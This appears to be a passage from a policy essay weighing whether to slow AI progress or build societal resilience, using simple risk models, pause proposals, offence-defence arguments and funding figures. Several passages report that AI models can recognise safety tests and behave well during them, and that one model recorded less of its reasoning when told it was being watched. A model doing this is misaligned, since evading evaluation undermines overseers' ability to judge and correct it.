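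A short wait lowers the chance of failure at a rate of *r* · *P*. It also carries a cost of *m* · (1 − *P*), because a catastrophe during the wait changes the outcome only if the system would have worked. Waiting therefore pays as long as:

*P* / (1 − *P*) > *m* / *r*

The best time to deploy is when the two sides are equal. Suppose *P* is 20%, *r* is 30% a year and *m* is 1% a year. The left side starts at 0.25 and the right side is about 0.03, so waiting is better. After about six years, *P* has fallen to 3.2% and the two sides are equal. Waiting until then raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 91%, after accounting for the risk during those six years.

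If *r* is only 1% a year, the right side is 1 and the company should deploy immediately. Waiting six years would lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to about 76%. In the next table, *P* stays at 20% and *m* at 1%, and only *r* changes.

| Yearly fall in failure risk (*r*) | Failure risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | none | 80% |
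| 5% | 16.7% | 3.6 years | 80.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.9 years | 84% |
| 30% | 3.2% | 6.1 years | 91% |
| 60% | 1.6% | 4.2 years | 94% |

In this example, waiting is not worthwhile if *r* is below 4%. The longest worthwhile waits come when safety improves at a moderate rate, because a short wait captures most of the gain if safety improves very quickly, and waiting gains little if it hardly improves.

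People who disagree about slowing down mostly disagree about *r*. Amodei's change of mind is consistent with this, since he thinks extra time would have improved safety little in 2023 but would improve it a lot now. Gan noted that nobody has measured *r*. Its size depends on what people do with the time. A year in which the best researchers work on alignment should lower the risk more than a year in which they prepare the next product.

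If *P* is 50%, as Christiano fears for the fastest path, any *r* above *m* justifies some delay. Raising the background hazard *m* from 1% to 5% shortens the best wait in the first example from six years to about one. Supporters of acceleration can argue that *m* is high during the transition, because existing AI models already help attackers and stronger ones would help defenders.

### Bostrom's short pause

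In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) includes ordinary deaths in the background hazard, which makes it much larger. He takes a "person-affecting" view, counting only the interests of people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart disease that would otherwise be fatal.

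He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) · 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

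The 97% threshold compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows for a delay during which safety improves. An average of 40 remaining years of life means a yearly death rate of 2.5%, so his result is close to the waiting rule with *m* at 2.5%. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay is about eight months when safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 2.6 years when it cuts the risk by 50% a year. If the initial risk is 50%, the best delays at those two rates are 9.4 and 3.9 years.

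In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to move quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities, and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months, and the easy gains to run out after a year or so. He would keep the pause short partly because systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous in the meantime, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons.

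Bostrom's plan is nearly the opposite of Christiano's. Bostrom would save the pause for the end, when it would add the most safety, while Christiano doubts that anyone will be able to stop then without preparing first. A company that had just built AGI would have to hold back an extremely valuable product while its rivals caught up. Bostrom's timing works only if someone can enforce the pause then, and the security and oversight Christiano wants would take time to build.

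A more basic objection to the person-affecting premise is that extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Someone who gives weight to those lives would accept a much longer wait to make the launch safer. Bostrom notes that his own 2003 work showed very long delays can be worthwhile from that perspective. He set that perspective aside in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and in an online version of the paper he warned readers not to fixate on the numbers or treat them as the whole answer.

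Even for people alive today, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would drop from 97% to 33%. Many people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When Bostrom allows for this caution, the best delays get somewhat longer. Medical progress could lengthen them much more. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years for a safer launch than they would by waiting ten years at today's rate of ageing.

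Bostrom also considers safety tests, which would let a developer launch early if the results were good and wait if they were bad. In his model, a dangerous system fails a test more often than a safe one. That may not hold if a dangerous system recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. If tests are this unreliable, even a well-timed pause may teach developers less than Bostrom expects.

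### Adopting AI gradually

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman made a different argument for caution in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, first circulated in 2023. They studied a technology that raises growth in many sectors but may turn out to do serious harm. Society learns about the harm only over time, and some sectors cannot easily go back to the old technology if the harm occurs. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as people become more confident that it is safe.

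Suppose a welfare agency wants an AI system to decide claims. The system would save £10 million a year, but it has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If every office used the flawed system, repairing the damage would cost £100 million. A one-year trial in a tenth of the offices would give up £9 million of savings but cut the expected cost of the flaw from £20 million to £2 million, a net gain of £9 million. The trial would waste money if the agency could undo the damage by switching the system off. It would also fail if the flaw showed up only when every office used the system at once.

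Acemoglu and Lensman found that it can be better to adopt a more promising technology more slowly. If the damage a technology could do grows in line with its productivity, faster improvement also increases the harm done when something goes wrong. Firms tend to adopt too quickly because other people bear part of that harm.

Charles Jones's later work supports caution less clearly. In a 2024 model that Bostrom summarises, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner accepts a much higher total risk.

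Society can adopt AI gradually without slowing the development of stronger models. A government can limit AI in its own benefits offices while companies keep building, and Rodriguez points out that companies could also stop building stronger models while everyone kept using today's. The right choice depends on the danger. Gradual adoption helps with harms from ordinary use, such as a hospital relying on a faulty system. It does little about terrorists, who will ignore any adoption schedule, so only limits on what companies build or release can delay their access.

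### Whether society would use the time

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University and OpenAI, doubts that a pause would lead to much useful adaptation. Amodei's account of the past few years gives this view some support. He wrote in June that policymakers had been hard to persuade while AI looked like an ordinary consumer technology, and that nobody could design good rules for effects that had not yet appeared. Governments became more willing to act after Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic unveiled in 2026, showed that frontier AI posed a real threat to computer security. If people prepare mainly for dangers they have already seen, a pause before a danger appears may only postpone the preparation.

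This objection is weaker once a danger is visible. A water company that knows about its software flaws can use an extra six months to fix them, and a parliament can use the time to work on a bill already before it. A pause is therefore more likely to help society prepare for capabilities that AI already has than for those it may have in three years.

A pause can also do damage, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. If a pause comes too early and nothing goes wrong, people may refuse a later one that they need. A military exemption could push the work into secret projects with less oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving throughout the pause, so that AI jumps ahead when it ends and society has no chance to adjust gradually. Governments might also build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep using it afterward.

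AI companies most often cite competition as their reason for not slowing down alone. If OpenAI stops for a month, its competitors gain a month, and they may also win its customers and researchers. Rodriguez argues that a pause will put a company further behind as AI takes over more of the research, because a rival with thousands of AIs doing research around the clock could make several months' progress in one month. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection. Rodriguez concludes that someone has to set rules for all companies at once.

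Governments have shown little interest in such rules. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and guarding against theft. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is already large enough to make competition with China a weak objection to slowing down. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it.

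Any agreement would need a way to check that companies keep to it. Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, so governments could cap how much a company may use to train one model. But companies also improve their models by finding more efficient methods. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones while reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. A fixed cap would therefore become less effective every year.

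A second option is to measure the models themselves. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published data in November 2026 on how its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had improved over time, and it proposed that the industry use this measure to track the pace of progress. The companies would supply these figures, so someone would still have to verify them. Embedded evaluators could do this, but Mowshowitz reports that companies promised them employee-like access and have given them less, partly to protect trade secrets.

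A third option is to use checkpoints. A company may continue development until its model reaches a dangerous level of capability, and must then prove that the model is safe before making it stronger. This causes no more delay than the safety work requires. But it depends on tests that models can often recognise as tests, and a model that has reached the checkpoint already exists, so someone could steal it.

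### What the 2026 pauses bought

OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks in the summer of 2026 and also held back its largest planned training run. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests, according to Rodriguez. The testers found that Astra often recognised when it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

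The pause may well have made OpenAI's systems harder to break into. It did not answer the question the tests were meant to answer, perhaps because two weeks is too short to invent better tests. In terms of the waiting rule, a pause like this can improve security fairly quickly, but it lowers the risk of misalignment only if researchers have methods that work.

Anthropic has published more about its own delay. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and may postpone it again if its security and alignment are not ready. Mynavi News reports that over the past few months the company has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and that it is moving more than a hundred others. It has begun to require tightly restricted computer clusters for work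 on its most sensitive models, and it is reviewing the data and practice tasks it uses in training.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research during those two weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

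Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If there are six more generations of models, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only twelve weeks. He had earlier compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h. After reading the new commitment, he thought 85 km/h would have been fairer.

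Outsiders also have no way to confirm the longer delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic decides for itself when the work is good enough to continue. The blogger still believes the company postponed something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

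The pauses gave the rest of society little extra time. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, so hospitals and water companies still had to deal with stronger models that month. Anthropic's pause may delay a later model by several weeks, which could help if other companies do not release similar models in the meantime. So far the documented benefits are better security and more safety staff within the two companies. Neither has published an estimate of how much these changes have lowered the risk.

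## The case for building defences and resilience first

Extra time protects institutions such as hospitals only if people use it to build defences. Some researchers therefore care less about the overall speed of progress than about differential development (influencing which technologies come first) and resilience (how well society can absorb the dangerous ones).

### The order in which technologies arrive

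Bostrom proposed differential development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought that nobody could block a technology with large commercial potential for long, but that people could influence how quickly different technologies arrive and in what order.

If a new tool for attackers appears in 12 months and the defence against it in 36, society is exposed for the 24 months in between. The next table shows how that gap changes if the defence depends on the same research as the attack.

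| Change | Attack tool arrives | Defence arrives | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 36 | 24 |
| All research twice as fast | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 |
| All research half as fast | Month 24 | Month 72 | 48 |
| Attack tool alone delayed by a year | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 |
| Defence alone 18 months sooner | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 |

Doubling the speed of everything halves the period of exposure, as supporters of acceleration would expect. But if the defence takes 36 months however fast research goes, perhaps because it depends on training inspectors, doubling the speed of everything else lengthens the exposure from 24 months to 30, and halving it shortens the exposure to 12. Finishing the defence sooner shortens the exposure in both cases, provided that money or effort can speed it up. A government can therefore fund the defence without first deciding whether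 AI progress should be faster or slower.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the principle into advice for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, for example by removing hidden goals from an AI model. A defensive technology limits the damage without changing the risky technology, for example by helping a newspaper tell a real recording from a fake. A substitute provides a similar benefit with less risk. For example, a bank might use a narrow program that can only read invoices instead of a general AI agent with access to its accounts.

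Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the idea more political in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), calling it defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". He fears that if a few companies or governments control AI to keep it safe, they could gain lasting power over everyone else. He prefers defences that people can use without a central authority, such as cleaner indoor air, more secure software, and systems that let the public add context to misleading posts. He still wants the option to slow AI down, and in a follow-up essay in January 2025 he considered cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if weaker measures, such as making companies liable for harm, were not enough.

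Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the research group Forethought, apply the principle to AI itself in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They propose speeding up particular uses of AI, including forecasting, helping rivals negotiate and verify agreements, and automating safety research. A general-purpose model may be capable enough for one of these uses long before anyone builds the tool for it. Developers can shorten that delay without a stronger model by collecting the right training data, writing software around existing models and setting aside computing power.

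### Choosing a protective tool

A funder has to ask how much harm a tool would prevent, how much sooner funding would make it available, and how many of the people at risk would use it. Even a very good tool can be a poor choice for funding if companies are about to build it anyway.

For example, a fraud detector might reach 90% of the people at risk from a new kind of scam and prevent 80% of the harm to those it reaches. But banks already want it, so a grant brings it forward by only one month. The grant therefore prevents 0.72 months' worth of the scam's harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 1). A tool for small charities might reach only half of them and prevent only 30% of the harm to those it reaches, but a grant might bring it forward by 18 months because nobody else would pay for it. If the charities face a similar amount of harm, that grant prevents 2.7 months' worth (0.5 × 0.3 × 18), nearly four times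 as much.

Many tools help both attackers and defenders. A model that predicts which message will persuade a worried parent can help a vaccination campaign or a swindler. Safety research has the same problem. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as a safety technique, but it then helped turn chatbots into popular products, which drew more money into building stronger models.

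Some protective tools, such as a hospital's backup generator, offer attackers almost nothing. When a tool is useful to both attackers and defenders, its effect depends on who has the better version and when. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and two universities, notes that widely available models may lag behind the most advanced ones, so governments could use the strongest models for defence before attackers have anything similar. AI companies have begun to apply this idea by giving cyber defenders early access to their models.

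Giving defenders early access conflicts with part of Buterin's approach. It works only if a company or government decides who counts as a defender, and he wants defences that don't give anyone that power. But if everyone gets a tool at the same time, defenders have no head start.

### Why attackers may gain first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the relative ease of attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. They found that in some conflicts, including invasions and the search for software flaws, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

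A simplified version of the software case shows why. Each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can exploit only the flaws it finds and the defender misses, so the share of flaws open to attack is *p* · (1 − *p*). This share is small when both sides search very little, because the attacker finds few flaws, and also when both search thoroughly, because the defender has already repaired nearly everything the attacker finds. It is largest at *p* = 50%.

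A repair protects only the organisations that install it. If a share *q* of organisations install each repair, the average share of flaws open to attack becomes *p* · (1 − *q* · *p*).

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Open to attack if everyone installs repairs | Open to attack if 60% install them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 30% | 21% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | 21% | 41% |
| 90% | 9% | 41% |
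| 99% | 1% | 40% |

AI makes searching easier for both sides, which moves society down the table. Attacks may therefore rise at first even if defenders will eventually have the advantage, so an early rise does not prove that AI permanently favours attackers. A supporter of acceleration could conclude that society should get past the middle rows quickly.

Society could also avoid the worst case in the table by letting defenders search for flaws first. If everyone installs repairs, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each flaw by the time attackers have a 50% chance, only 5% of flaws are open to attack. The figure is 25% if the two sides advance together and both have a 50% chance.

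If only 60% of organisations install repairs, the later advantage for defenders nearly disappears. If half or fewer do, defenders never gain it, and every improvement in searching for flaws makes the average organisation less safe. The transition period could then end for a large bank but continue indefinitely for a village school.

The model also assumes a fixed stock of flaws, although programmers keep writing new code. It applies only to dangers that defenders can find and remove in advance. Nobody can make people immune to every possible virus, for example, so defenders may not gain the later advantage in biology.

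### Limiting harm after a capability spreads

Some dangerous capabilities will arrive before the defences against them, however carefully funders choose what to support. Adaptation means changing society so that a given AI capability does less harm once it exists. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) compare adaptation to AI with adaptation to climate change, which countries pursue alongside cutting emissions.

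They argue that governments will find it harder to control AI models as more organisations become able to build them. In 2020, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from models whose weights are public. Restrictions also block good uses, since a model barred from discussing virology is less useful to a medical student.

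Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely, defence makes it less likely to cause harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

In one of their examples, a campaign worker tries to manipulate an election by using AI to make a recording in which a rival candidate seems to announce that the vote has moved to Thursday. The initial harm occurs when voters believe it, and the wider effects include lost votes and less trust in the result.

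- **Avoidance:** Parliament makes this kind of interference a crime, and social media companies require evidence that a person is behind each new account.
- **Defence:** Cameras and editing software record where genuine footage came from, platforms label suspected fakes, and public campaigns teach voters to check the date with the election office.
- **Remedy:** Independent investigators publish what happened. In an extreme case the government reruns the vote, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done after flawed elections.

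To keep such measures up to date, a society has to repeatedly identify and assess the risks, compare possible responses, put the best ones into practice, and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to do this well.

An election agency would begin by working out who might make a fake recording, how it would reach voters and how many would believe it. It may find that the threat is smaller than people assume. *At a glance*, a list of essays by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, includes a 2024 piece on 78 election deepfakes titled "Political Misinformation is not an AI Problem." The agency would then weigh the drawbacks of each response. Checking that a person is behind every account could expose dissidents who need to stay anonymous, while a telephone line for confirming voting times is cheap and harms nobody. After the election,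 the agency would test whether voters who saw a correction knew the right date, then repeat the process using what it had learned.

An agency that learns mainly from national elections may complete one round of this cycle every four years. At a doubling time of four months, AI models' time horizons would double twelve times between rounds, so the agency also needs to learn from other countries' elections and from tests of new models. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that AI companies release new models in stages, which gives society more time to adapt. People who want resilience first therefore ask for some of the same things as people who want to slow AI progress.

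### Measuring preparedness

A government that wants to improve its resilience needs to know where it is weak. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) adapt methods for assessing resilience to natural disasters and other shocks into a set of indicators to identify such weaknesses. They apply the framework to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks.

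The framework has three parts. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as poverty or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and security specialists. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training programmes and security standards. For example, the number of specialists affects how well a country copes this year, and the number of students in training affects how well it adapts over the next decade.

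In a trial on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues found several possible improvements, including larger stockpiles for health emergencies and better security practices across government. They didn't give the country a score, because nobody has defined what adequate resilience to AI would be. Up-to-date figures were often hard to find, and many of the available sources only ranked countries against each other, which doesn't show whether even the top country is prepared.

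Some indicators are also only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. One possible proxy for the number of security professionals is the number of users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but most programmers are not security specialists. Officials can use the framework to find gaps, but they cannot yet use it to estimate how much a year of preparation reduces the danger, which they would need to know to decide how long a slowdown should last.

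### Resilience as a competitive advantage

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that preparation could help a country win the AI race, though governments that fear losing may see it as a disadvantage. He compares being first to build very advanced AI to a sprint, and benefiting from its use over many years to a marathon. Accidents, misuse and social disruption would use up some of the benefits, so the country with the most left over would be ahead in the long run.

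Jackson expects frequent accidents because companies are adding AI agents to systems that are already complex. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable when the parts of a system interact in unforeseen ways and leave little time to correct errors. Jackson also cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter of the companies used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

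He describes four futures, from small accidents that barely reduce the benefits of AI to damage that greatly exceeds them. In the two middle cases, costs are slightly below or slightly above benefits. In his illustration, a country that starts late has a 5% cost advantage over the leader, which is enough to eventually overtake it in both cases.

This depends heavily on the size of the costs, as an invented example shows. If AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the leader 90, the leader keeps 10. A rival with costs 5% lower keeps 14.5, and if it starts five years later, its total gains overtake the leader's about 16 years after the leader started. If the leader's costs are 102, it loses 2 a year while the rival gains about 3. If they are only 20, the leader keeps 80 and the rival 81, and catching up takes about 400 years.

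Jackson says that resilience matters less when accidents are small. His illustration also holds each country's costs constant and ignores the possibility that the leading country could use its early profits or military power to stay ahead. The argument is therefore strongest if AI turns out to be very disruptive. It still gives governments that reject a slowdown, such as Trump's, a selfish reason to prepare.

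### Slow adoption and the case against restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should generally prefer resilience to restrictions on AI. They first made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Electricity's effect on productivity figures became clear only nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

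They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models with public weights. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so the limits would have to become stricter every year. If only a few companies could build models, many products would depend on the same models, and a single flaw could affect them all.

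Most of the resilience policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help whatever happens to AI. These include supporting a free press, hiring more technical experts in government, building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. Others, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue those policies cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon could reject those policies and still accept the rest of the programme.

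Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main claim since then. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Other essays on their list argue that AI will not replace software engineers (June 2026) and that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research (August 2026). The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic doesn't directly contradict them, because they had said in 2025 that the effects would be slow however fast AI methods improved.

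Data on adoption partly support them. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Two years later, 37% of respondents to a McKinsey survey said that AI contributed to their organisation's operating profit, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. Counts of use can be much higher. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that 65% of businesses already use autonomous agents, while Deloitte, which surveyed only companies that had already adopted AI, found moderate use at fewer than a quarter of them.

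These figures show that effects on business have lagged behind use so far, but chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022, which is too short a time to tell whether the lag will last for decades.

Slow adoption also gives little reassurance about terrorism, because attackers skip most of the adoption process. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in May 2026, responding to the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance. In 2025 they said that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. A year later they still pointed to that history, but warned that AI might upset the balance again and said they did not expect the transition to be smooth by default.

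The case against restriction then depends on how much time a restriction can gain. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. A few months would cover only part of the eighteen months a hospital might need to install new protection, so governments would have to start building resilience well before a restriction expired. But if a defence takes years to spread, people are exposed for years, and a restriction of even a few months could prevent many attacks.

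Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with people who use AI for their own ends, but some attacks, like the one on Hugging Face, are ordered by nobody. Better security would help against both kinds, though making models more widely available would also increase the number of systems that might do something nobody asked for.

### Where preparation can fail

Societies often adapt by responding to harms after they happen. This works fairly well for scams, because thousands of criminals target many victims and companies can see the pattern. In Transformer's *The quest to build better defenses for AI risks*, Jamie Bernardi said he felt "somewhat encouraged" by how much adaptation happens naturally. But the same article quotes Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, on crimes that very few people attempt and that could kill millions the first time they succeed. The usual example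 is an engineered pandemic, where society has no smaller version to learn from first.

Cotra suggests acting on warning signs instead, such as a test showing that an AI model can almost help an amateur make a weapon. This might give society months or even years of notice. Experts told Transformer that most defences would take six months to several years to scale up, so a short warning would come too late for many defences. Officials would also have to agree beforehand on which test result should release the money, or they could spend the warning period arguing about whether the danger was real.

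Leigh's point that countries wait for others to pay for safety also applies within a country, even to defences that already exist. A county that spends £100,000 on tracing fake recordings might save itself £40,000 and its neighbours £300,000. The region would save £340,000, but the county would lose £60,000 if it paid alone. Rocco Casagrande, who works on biological risks at the consultancy Deloitte, told Transformer that much of the technology already exists but that "the demand signal hasn't really been there."

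Narayanan and Kapoor explain that resilience is also politically harder than restricting a few AI companies, because a president can impose restrictions alone, while resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. They admit that the US government has a poor record of providing these. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support. Their preferred policy therefore depends on the kind of government capacity that they say is missing.

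The least protected organisations are also likely to be the last to get better defences. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. A national average can hide this gap, because a new security tool may soon protect most bank accounts while few rural water companies have anyone to install it. Some of these organisations are also adding new risks by using AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in *Load-Bearing* on 3 December that the use of AI in US critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

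### Who is paying

The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It has committed a combined $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases. The foundation didn't say in its March 2026 update how much will go to each, though ITPro attributed the whole sum to resilience.

In that update, OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including early spending towards the $25 billion. The money covers four areas, including AI resilience. The headline of Beaty (2026), *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, linked the pledge to job losses, which fall under another of the four areas.

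| Source and date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, long-term commitment | $25 billion | Curing diseases and AI resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation, March 2026 | At least $1 billion over a year, partly from the commitment above | Life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, community programmes |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $1 billion in subsidised access and support | Security for essential services |
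| OpenAI Foundation, October 2026 | $50 million | Community services, arts and local journalism |

OpenAI's September programme targets organisations that tend to be the last to adopt new defences. It offers AI security tools, training and technical help to water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks and nonprofits, starting in the United States, according to The Standard's *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (2026) describes a pilot that will give hands-on help to a first group of public bodies and water systems. Hands-on help matters because a small water company may have no one who could use a free tool. But much of the programme's $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products, so its value depends partly on what OpenAI would otherwise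 charge, and the recipients may later become paying customers.

The October grants went to 163 US nonprofits and averaged about $307,000 each. They followed a first round of $50 million launched in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) does not describe them as resilience funding, but money for local newspapers could help a town recognise a false rumour. A grant to a theatre probably offers little protection from AI.

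Government programmes are harder to add up, partly because people use "AI resilience" for everything from backup software to national security. More than 50 experts who spoke to ITPro could not agree on what it means. Governments have made some progress since May. Mowshowitz noted in November that the United States now has a national policy on screening orders for synthetic genetic material.

Developers are spending far more on advanced AI than on defences. Jackson puts US investment in advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even if OpenAI's $1 billion security programme were entirely cash and spent in a single year, it would be less than 1% of that.

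## Which dangers technology can remove and which need political decisions

More money for defences would help most against dangers that better tools can reduce. Other dangers come from conflicts over power, money or trust, and many people doubt that more capable technology can settle those. A better flood forecast, for example, gives every household along a river more time to leave, but the authorities still have to decide whose fields to flood to save the city downstream.

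A technical fix is a tool that removes or greatly reduces a danger without first requiring people to settle a conflict or change their behavior. A political response is a collective decision about rules, money, rights or power. Faster AI progress could end the dangers of the transition sooner if they have technical fixes, but if they need political responses, society may get stronger AI without getting any closer to a decision.

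### The argument over technical fixes

Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, traces the term "technological fix" to 1965 and the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that social problems are hard because many people have to change their behavior, while an engineering project needs far fewer people to agree. In a longer lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he noted that President Kennedy decided almost alone to send a man to the moon. Engineering results are also clearer. A rocket either reaches orbit or blows up, but nobody can say exactly when a city's air is clean enough.

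One of Weinberg's examples was the water shortage in Southern California. Reformers wanted people to use less water or to stay in parts of the country that had plenty. He wanted nuclear power stations to turn seawater into fresh water, which would take nothing from anyone else and let people keep their lawns. He also praised the intrauterine device, a contraceptive that a woman has to agree to only once, whereas she has to take the pill every day.

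Weinberg called such tools "incomplete and metastable", meaning they hold only until something disturbs them, and accepted that they often replace one social problem with another. He thought the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a quick fix for war, because it made leaders fear for their own survival, but admitted that the resulting peace was fragile. He concluded that technology would never replace social engineering, though it could make problems easier to solve and allow more time for peaceful change.

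Two years later, in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described problems that have no technical solution. He defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in people's values. His simple example was trying to win at noughts and crosses. No technique will beat an opponent who plays perfectly, so a player can win only by cheating or hitting the opponent, which means no longer playing the game.

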